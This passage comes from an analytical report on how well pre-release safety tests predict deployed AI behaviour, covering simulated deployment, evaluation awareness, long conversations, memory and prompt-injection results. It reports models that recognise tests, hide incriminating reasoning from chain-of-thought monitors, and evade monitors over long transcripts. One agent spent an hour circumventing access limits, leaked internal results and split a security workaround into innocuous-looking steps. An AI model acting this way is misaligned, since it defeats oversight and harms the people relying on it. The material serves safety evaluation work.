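A developer with an existing product can instead try to make P resemble Q. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off before a reply, and has the unreleased model write that reply. Automated graders count the misbehavior in these replies to forecast how the model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the company runs the same graders on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right, a check that few other safety claims get.

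In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but in the worst miss for GPT-5.4, the model used its browser tool as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, 21 times as often as forecast. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior for that model, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate, and they report that the data did not support it.

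Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error, which gives a rare measurement of how much distribution shift matters. Changes in what users wrote accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came from the simulation itself, for example from tools that didn't behave as they do in production. Ordinary drift in users' conversations therefore seems to be a modest problem, at least between successive ChatGPT models. But the sample left out API customers, enterprise accounts, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, and the researchers caution that the results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

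The rule of three also applies to simulation. OpenAI says these experiments can detect behaviors only if they occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of a million.

In the simulation of employees' Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same 54,218 tasks. Chance could easily move a count of 34 to anywhere between 24 and 47, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which is for behavior that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of severity 4 flags is below about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these.

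Both results depend on the monitor, which judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the 53% could reflect misbehavior that had become harder to detect. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation.

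OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about internal use because external deployments have a different distribution of tasks. Its employees mostly work in OpenAI's own code, with its tools and permissions. A customer's accounting system may produce contexts that no OpenAI engineer would, and in those contexts the 53% figure is at best a reason for mild optimism.

### What a zero supports

Astra scored 0% on the hacking exercises with planted targets, which OpenAI calls honeypots, compared with 55.4% for Sol. This is the most striking alignment result in the card. The test uses ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The honeypots held a second flag, and taking it required substantial effort, comparable to solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases.

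OpenAI designed the test after its models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. It did not build training environments to match the test, but its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The result of zero is therefore some evidence that Astra applies what it learned in those tasks to a situation it had not practiced.

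The result is strong evidence that the two models behave differently in the same contexts, because a drop from 55.4% to zero isn't noise unless the test was tiny. It is weaker evidence of an upper bound on Astra's own failure rate. A thousand independent runs with no failures would put the rate below 0.3%, but every run in this test involved one of the same two planted services, so the test covered few different situations no matter how many runs it included.

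The zero can't be used to estimate a rate for tasks other than hacking exercises of this kind. OpenAI writes that the test "provides limited evidence about other tasks". Astra did attack outside targets in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, which shows that a small change in context can change the result.

A further complication is that in the honeypot test, Astra reasoned considerably more often about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it than it did in the deployment simulation. Most of this reasoning was about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

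### Tests that a model can recognize

The discussion so far assumes that test contexts are a sample of deployment contexts, perhaps a skewed one. That assumption may fail if a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Such a model can behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere, and adding more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

The ability to tell tests from real use is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each commercial developer's family, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all six represent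 test prompts and deployment prompts differently at some layer, so a model may detect a test without writing anything about it.

Standard tests are even easier to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A format such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py was often enough to identify a test.

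These figures give a minimum for M in the bound on distribution shift. For one group of alignment tests, the detector recognized 99.99% of transcripts as tests. Transcripts that pass as real therefore make up about 95% of deployment but only 0.01% of the tests, which puts M above 9,000. With M that large, the bound guarantees nothing about deployment even after 3,000 clean tests. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could pass nearly all of them.

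It is less clear whether models do behave differently, and Li and colleagues deliberately measured only the ability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The effect probably varies with the model and the behavior, so a developer would have to measure it again for each release.

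Some evaluators already withhold judgment about a model's alignment when the model seems to recognize that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of these rates, and because it had only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the little misbehavior it saw was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

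Simulated deployment reduces the problem because the contexts come from real users. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12% of simulated ChatGPT transcripts as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. The method worked less well for Astra's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Awareness that the models put into words is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but they may have noticed tests without writing it down.

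Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it believes nothing real is at stake. In AISI's hacking challenges, Astra sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI notes that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, those attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But in earlier security incidents, AISI adds, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then acted outside their assigned scope.

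## Long contexts, long conversations and memory

Many safety tests consist of one prompt and one reply. After release, some users talk with a model for hours, and coding agents work through hundreds of thousands of tokens. People use "long context" for all of this, but the phrase covers four things that can change separately. Each gives its own reason why a result from short tests may not carry over:

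- The number of tokens. The model has to act on an instruction that makes up a smaller share of its input, and its training may have included few inputs of that length.
- The number of turns. Every reply is another chance to fail, even if the model is no likelier to fail at the hundredth turn than at the first.
- What the earlier turns said. Requests, concessions and mistakes stay in the context and can change the reply to the next message.
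- Memory from other sessions. A new conversation may start with notes about the user that no tester wrote.

In practice, the number of tokens, the number of turns and the history of what was said tend to grow together. If a model becomes less safe after a user has argued with it for fifty turns, any of the three could be the cause.

### Adding text

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, varied the amount of text while keeping the task the same. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts that agents carry out with simulated tools. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to each task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks.

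Longer contexts raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Its final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section reports that the rate fell only by half. GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared the limit of its context window. A developer therefore can't measure refusal on short tasks and apply a standard correction for length.

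Refusal rates alone also didn't show how safe an agent was. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that can't finish a harmless job will rarely finish a harmful one, so Grok refused less but could also do less damage. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A few refusals came only after the agent had begun using its tools, when it may already have done part of the job.

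The tests used models from 2025 and the easiest version of the benchmark, and the random tokens don't resemble anything a user would send. Some of the models also ran through an intermediary that may apply its own filters. The finding most likely to last is that the effect differs between models, so each new model needs its own test.

Length does more harm when the model also has to work out what someone is asking for. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models 100 harmful requests in two forms. The context either stated the request outright or split it into separate parts that the model had to piece together. The table gives the average share of responses that did not fulfill the harmful aim.

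| | No added text | 64,000 tokens of book text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim stated outright | 100% | 95% |
| Aim the model has to infer | 55% | 42% |

When the models had to infer the aim of a request, their performance was 45 percentage points lower even without added text. Adding text lowered it by another 13 points, compared with 5 for requests stated outright. A test suite of explicit requests would therefore make these models seem nearly unaffected by length.

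A control experiment provides evidence against the explanation that the models did worse on inferred aims because they lost track of the material. When the researchers split up harmless aims in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. It evidently could put the pieces together, but often failed to refuse when the resulting aim was harmful. More reasoning helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safe share on inferred aims rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort, so a result at one effort setting is weak evidence about another.

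Results varied widely around the averages. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55% even on explicit requests, while Qwen3-next did better on some inferred aims when the context was longer. Fu and colleagues built these contexts as attacks, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. They counted a response as unsafe only if it got the judge's highest score for harm, so partial help counted as safe.

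### From one reply to a whole conversation

Suppose each of a model's replies is safe with probability 99.9%, whatever came before it. The probability that n replies in a row are all safe is then 0.999^n, which is about 90% for 100 replies and about 37% for 1,000. For 99% of 100-reply conversations to be free of failures, each reply would need to be safe with a probability of about 99.99%. A claim that a model is "99.9% safe" therefore means little unless the developer says whether it applies to replies or conversations. This compounding also accounts for part of the gap between Fable 5.1's single-turn and multi-turn scores on self-harm.

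This calculation assumes that the replies are independent, and that assumption has two problems. One is that failures can cluster. If the failure rate at each of 100 turns is 0.1%, the share of conversations with at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same one conversation in a thousand fails at every turn, to 10%, if no conversation fails twice. Independence gives 9.5%, which is close to the top of the range, so the calculation is usually pessimistic for a developer whose per-turn rate holds at every turn.

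The other problem is more serious. The per-turn rate usually comes from tests of the first turn, and later turns have different contexts. The correct formula for the probability of no failure in n turns is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where h_t is the probability of a failure at turn t, given that there has been none so far. Statisticians call h_t the hazard and use it to study how long patients or machine parts survive. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to conversations in which a user keeps challenging a model's correct answer, and estimates the risk at each round from the conversation up to that point.

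The 90% figure assumes that every h_t is 0.1%. If the hazard were 0.1% for the first 20 turns and 1% for the next 80, only 44% of conversations would get through all 100 turns without a failure. Someone who tested 20-turn conversations would see 98% of them pass and extrapolate to 90% for 100 turns.

Measured hazards vary over a conversation, in ways that differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a simulated self-control test in which a model playing an assigned character has to hold off eating for up to 20 minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had one peak early and another after minute 14, so a ten-minute test would have missed the second peak. Waiting to eat is very different from refusing a dangerous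 request, so these patterns may not carry over to safety, but they show that a constant hazard is a poor default assumption.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) measured per-turn and per-conversation rates on the same data. The study tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations. In each, a user with serious symptoms says they plan to treat themselves, asks for medication advice, and follows up twice in different terms. A reply counted as unsafe if it helped with the plan, for example by recommending a drug or a dose. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third.

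If these failures were independent, 87% of conversations would contain at least one. The actual figure was 71.6%, so failures clustered. The second reply was unsafe in 54% of conversations where the first was safe, and in 88% of those where the first was unsafe. A model that has already recommended a drug has that recommendation in its context, which could make it more likely to give the dose. But some clustering would appear even without this effect, because the figures combine models that differ a great deal. After a safe first reply, Grok 4.3 went on to give an unsafe one in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

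A tester who had only the first-turn failure rate of 26.4% and assumed that turns fail independently would have predicted failures in 60% of conversations. The actual share was higher, because the rise in the per-turn rate increased it more than the clustering of failures reduced it. The number of turns can't explain the rise by itself, since the rate fell again at the third turn. The wording of the follow-ups probably matters, because they asked about the same treatment in ways that sound more like general questions. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt and turned reasoning off where they could, so finished medical products may do better.

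### Users who don't give up

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models in conversations much longer than three turns. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

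They measured length as "depth", the number of messages from both sides. Depth 11 is the model's 6th reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they generated two alternatives for every message and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths per run, with ten runs for each model and request. Beyond that there are too many branches to follow, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier judged safe at each point.

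| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are per turn. A conversation is safe throughout only if every reply is safe, including the 51st, so at most 15% of Gemma's long conversations about the medical request were safe throughout.

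On average, the safe share fell by 47 points between the 1st and 6th replies and by another 19 over the next 45. If that pattern is general, a six-reply test would reveal most of the problem with far fewer replies, though it would still overstate safety in hour-long conversations.

The classifier judged a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies got worse, which suggests that the user wasn't simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation's history matters, including the model's own earlier concessions, and not only the latest message. They caution that a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim. They also don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's previous replies all changed together. The study had no neutral conversations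 of the same length for comparison.

The study covers two requests and relies on one classifier, which may judge borderline medical advice differently from a doctor. The models are small by 2026 standards, and a model with three billion parameters may not behave like a determined person over fifty turns. The result shows that a large decline can happen under sustained pressure, but not how common such declines are or how large they would be in a leading commercial model.

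There is some qualitative evidence for a much stronger model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts of its multi-turn tests and concluded that how reliably it maintains a safety judgment through a long conversation needs further work. The model sometimes relaxed limits it had already set, or helped before it had established what the user wanted. It was also somewhat more open than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as calling it an academic exercise. The reviewers did not find these patterns pervasive, and the model still declined the most harmful steps. These failures are much milder than those in the open-weight models, but they also develop over the course of a conversation, so single-prompt tests would not reveal them.

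### Instructions that drop out of the context

Text can also be lost from the context during a long session. When an agent's context is nearly full, the software around it usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what the summaries leave out. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or basing its version on the original. These three rules appear only in the user's first message, so after compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

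The agents' task scores showed little sign of this. For the two models with million-token context windows, scores barely changed between frequent and rare compaction. The agent's work is saved in files, which it can reread, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A developer who judged compaction by benchmark scores would conclude that it does no harm.

Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in records of real coding sessions. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Of these instructions, prohibitions matter most for safety, but they concern things the agent hasn't done, which a summary focused on progress can easily omit.

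An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it, since it may never have a reason to go online or copy anything. The experiment with the three rules used only two programming tasks, and it compacted the context earlier than most products would, which is usually when the window is 90% to 95% full. A model with a million-token window reaches that point much less often, so the figure for ten compactions describes very long sessions or small windows. In this setup the system prompt returns after every compaction, so a company that wants a rule to last can put it there, but a user who types "don't delete anything until I confirm" into the chat usually can't.

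A test of whether an agent obeys its user's restrictions covers only the part of a session in which the restrictions are still in the context. To extend the claim to longer sessions, a developer has to test the model together with the software that compacts its context.

### Memory from earlier sessions

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can store notes about their users, so a tester who starts with an empty memory is testing a configuration a long-time user no longer has.

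Even harmless memories about a user can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same harmful questions with and without memories of an invented user's ordinary life, such as hobbies, work and plans. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the questions without memories and to between 25% and 29% with them, depending on which of five memory systems was used. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%.

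The experiment retrieved only three memories per question, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the cause. Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the memories. In one of their examples, memories of a user's hiking trips led the model to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires. When they added more conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, harmful answers rose mainly in related categories.

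Using what one knows about a person to interpret their question is often right, and developers build memory so that models can do this. A keen hiker, for example, is probably more likely than a stranger to be asking about campfires. But a few innocent facts about someone are weak evidence of what they intend with a dangerous request, and these models seem to have given such facts too much weight. The models are no longer recent, and newer ones may be better at this.

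*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two more everyday problems. In half of the problem cases, the memories were irrelevant to the question and should not have influenced the answer. The median failure rate for these was 53%. In the other half, the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, and the model should have given an objective answer anyway. The median failure rate for these was 97%.

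Those numbers come from cases selected for difficulty, so they are not everyday rates. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made a few models fail, kept the ones that also made other models fail, and had people check that they were realistic. The 97% therefore means that these cases are difficult for almost every model. A user with a random set of memories and a random question would run into these problems much less often, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much less.

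Memory also affects which unit a safety rate should use. If a mistake in one conversation ends up in the notes, it can influence every later conversation with that user. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored interactions can later be mistaken for legitimate knowledge, so a temporary failure becomes a lasting one. It recommends testing whether an attacker's influence persists across sessions, what effects outdated memories have, and whether memory cleanup procedures work. For a product with memory, a failure rate per user over several months would be more informative than a rate per conversation, though it would take much longer to measure.

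### OpenAI's statements, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI can observe far longer and more varied interactions than any outside researcher can, and it has published three accounts of what goes wrong in them. It published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

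The statement gives no rates, so we can't tell how often this happened. But it is stronger evidence than any simulation that the problem exists outside the laboratory, because OpenAI was describing its own product and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The company also said it was working to make ChatGPT still respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another.

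The following May, OpenAI reported progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes further training and a new feature called "safety summaries". A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. A few notes can change how a model interprets a request, which caused trouble in the memory experiments. Safety summaries use the same effect to make the model more cautious.

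In tests built to be difficult, the share of safe responses in long single conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the figures are hard to interpret. If they are relative increases, a 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate could not have been above 67%, because no rate can exceed 100%, so the earlier version would have failed at least a third of these hard cases about self-harm. OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

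Both statements were about chat, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) concerns a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way around limits on outside access, then published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it deliberately worked around a security check in a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

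A model that keeps trying for an hour to get past a barrier has many more chances to do something unwanted than one that gives up immediately. It also learns from each failed attempt, so the risk at each step can rise during the run even if nobody is putting pressure on the model.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model further. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. That fits what Salle and colleagues saw in compaction summaries, although OpenAI does not say whether compaction was the cause. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

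A monitor that reads long trajectories has the same difficulty with length as the model it watches. In May 2026, Martin and Roger reported in *Classifier Context Rot* that three leading models missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. In the tests that varied the position of the action, detection was worst in the middle of a transcript and better when the monitor checked repeatedly during the run.

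OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every missed action to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This result covers only a few weeks of monitored use by OpenAI's own staff, and the company did not publish the number of runs behind it.

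OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the length of the runs a model will perform in deployment. A developer can build such an evaluation from existing records when people already use similar models for runs of that length. When a new model can work for much longer than its predecessors, those records don't exist until someone starts using it.

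## One model on many deployment surfaces

A test of the right length can still be run on the wrong product. A claim that "Fable 5.1 refuses harmful requests" could be about claude.ai, Claude Code, Cowork or a product that another company builds on the API. On some of these surfaces, a different model sometimes writes the reply.

### What a system prompt changes

Anthropic ran many of its tests of Fable 5.1 both on the bare API and with the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic's additional production safeguards were off in both cases, so the main difference between the two setups is the prompt.

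| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single-turn: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Disordered eating, single-turn: harmless responses | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Child safety, single-turn: harmless responses | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, multi-turn: conversations appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6%) | 100% |
| Election integrity, multi-turn: conversations appropriate throughout | 90% (± 5%) | 88% (± 6%) |
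| Benign requests, single-turn: refused | 0% | 0.34% |

On the broad set of harmful requests, the prompt cut failures from about 53 per thousand to about 5. Many of the API failures were mild. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use. With the prompt, the model also refused slightly more benign requests, about three in a thousand on claude.ai compared with none on the API. The prompt didn't help on every test, as the election scores show.

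The single-turn child safety results differed little between surfaces. In longer conversations on the API, however, the model sometimes accepted a claim that a request was academic or protective and gave specific details of grooming tactics. Anthropic says that protective literature already contains this level of detail, and that the claude.ai prompt strongly reduced the behavior. Self-harm scores also improved with the prompt.

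The surface can reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the harmful requests on the API, a higher rate than Fable 5.1, and to 98.54% on claude.ai, a lower rate than Fable 5.1. On this test, Fable 5.1 is therefore safer than Opus 5 on claude.ai but not on the API. Anthropic had reported a similar benefit from the claude.ai prompt when it released Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 isn't the only model the prompt helps.

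An outside company can get some of this protection by reusing the claude.ai prompt, which Anthropic publishes in its developer documentation. The company would need to rewrite the parts that describe the chat site, and the result would be a new, untested configuration.

System prompts can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state things it knows are false, if it judges the harm to be low. An outside product with a badly written prompt could therefore behave worse than the bare API, so the figures in the middle column are not a lower limit.

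### Prompt injection in coding, computer and browser agents

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection separately in three kinds of agent, with and without probes. The probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Surface | Without probes | With probes |
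|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 (full auto mode) |

These rows don't rank the surfaces by danger, because the tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test described earlier used fixed attacks and allowed ten attempts. A stronger attacker raised the coding rate sixfold on the same 40 scenarios, so an equally strong attacker might have produced a much higher rate in the browser test too. Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know their target's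 setup, and they risk detection when they keep trying.

The coding figures also mostly measure Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model for requests that the cybersecurity classifier flags. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, and no attack on them succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and attacks again succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

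If Fable 5.1 were as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, we would expect about 36 successful attacks in those 369 requests, so luck doesn't explain the zero. But the classifier routed requests between the two models, and the ones it sent to Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. The zeros are therefore good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists injection on the requests it handles, but weaker evidence that it would resist the attacks in requests sent to Opus 4.8.

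A safeguard against misuse seems to have made these coding agents easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect did not appear on an outside benchmark of prompt injections, where attacks succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 or the fallback model answered. Without the fallback, an API customer's coding agent would have more requests blocked and a different rate of successful injections, possibly a lower one.

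Fallbacks also complicate claims about alignment. When it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". For the 5.1 release, it also measured the version with fallbacks and found it slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The difference was small, so the earlier inference was probably not far off, but it applied results from one model to a product that contained more than one.

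Outside testers have had to decide which system they were scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores under Fable 5's name, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

### A confirmation policy for agents

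OpenAI tested how much an agent's safety depends on its instructions. It placed GPT-6 Astra and older models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. In one version, the agent also received a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval first, such as making a purchase. Users get this policy by default. The table gives the share of misaligned outcomes.

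| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

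The policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half and its unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. A claim that Sol misbehaves in 8% of these tasks would badly understate the rate for a product whose builder left the policy out. Astra behaved better without the policy than Sol did with it, and adding the policy made little difference to Astra's behavior.

OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions as well as to follow the policy. The most likely explanation for the table is that Astra already does much of what the policy requires. Good behavior that comes from the weights reaches every product that uses them, even those that don't include the policy, so on this evidence a claim about Astra depends less on the deployment surface than one about Sol. However, the table doesn't give sample sizes, so the drop from 3.4% to 3.0% and the slight rise in data exfiltration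 could both be chance. It also covers only one kind of work and one policy.

### When the tested safeguards differ from the deployed ones

Both companies run many tests with their production safeguards off. OpenAI does this to make sure the model behaves well enough on its own. The results may overstate the risk on OpenAI's own products. For example, OpenAI thinks its other controls would plausibly have stopped many of Astra's attempts to get around barriers. Its tests of whether Astra deceives users also left out a standard developer prompt that all of OpenAI's own surfaces include to prevent deception.

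Overstating the risk is fairly harmless for a cautious reader, but a test can also understate it. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have understated the injection risk in Anthropic's coding setup, because the fallback was more vulnerable.

The opposite mismatch arises when a developer tests with safeguards on and an outside company builds a product without them. In the browser test of Fable 5.1, the zero rate depended on auto mode, which comes with Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds a browser agent on the API can't rely on that result. The 2.64% rate without safeguards is closer to its situation, but Anthropic measured it inside Cowork, with Cowork's tools and instructions.

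Outside products inherit some protection. Anthropic applies further safeguards to API traffic in production, and reports that they reduced several of the weaknesses it found in the bare model. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior on Codex, ChatGPT and its Responses API. The monitor can pause a conversation that looks seriously wrong. When some Responses API requests arrive with nothing to link them, though, it can send an alert but can't follow the whole trajectory or pause it automatically. OpenAI doesn't run the monitor on its older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

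The cards leave much of the remaining work to outside developers, some of it required and some optional. Anthropic "encourages" API developers to add system-prompt safeguards for child safety, much as it does for self-harm. Its Usage Policy requires companies that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards. OpenAI offers API customers optional tools, such as alerts about possible misalignment and an identifier that lets OpenAI act against one abusive user instead of a whole application.

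This division is partly reasonable, since only the outside developer knows who its users are and what its agent can access. But the model's developer knows far more about how the model fails, and its encouragement isn't evidence that anyone followed it. A user of a homework app built on Fable 5.1 can't tell from Anthropic's card whether the app resembles the configuration that scored 84% on child safety or the one that scored 100%.

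### Dots, a surface added after release

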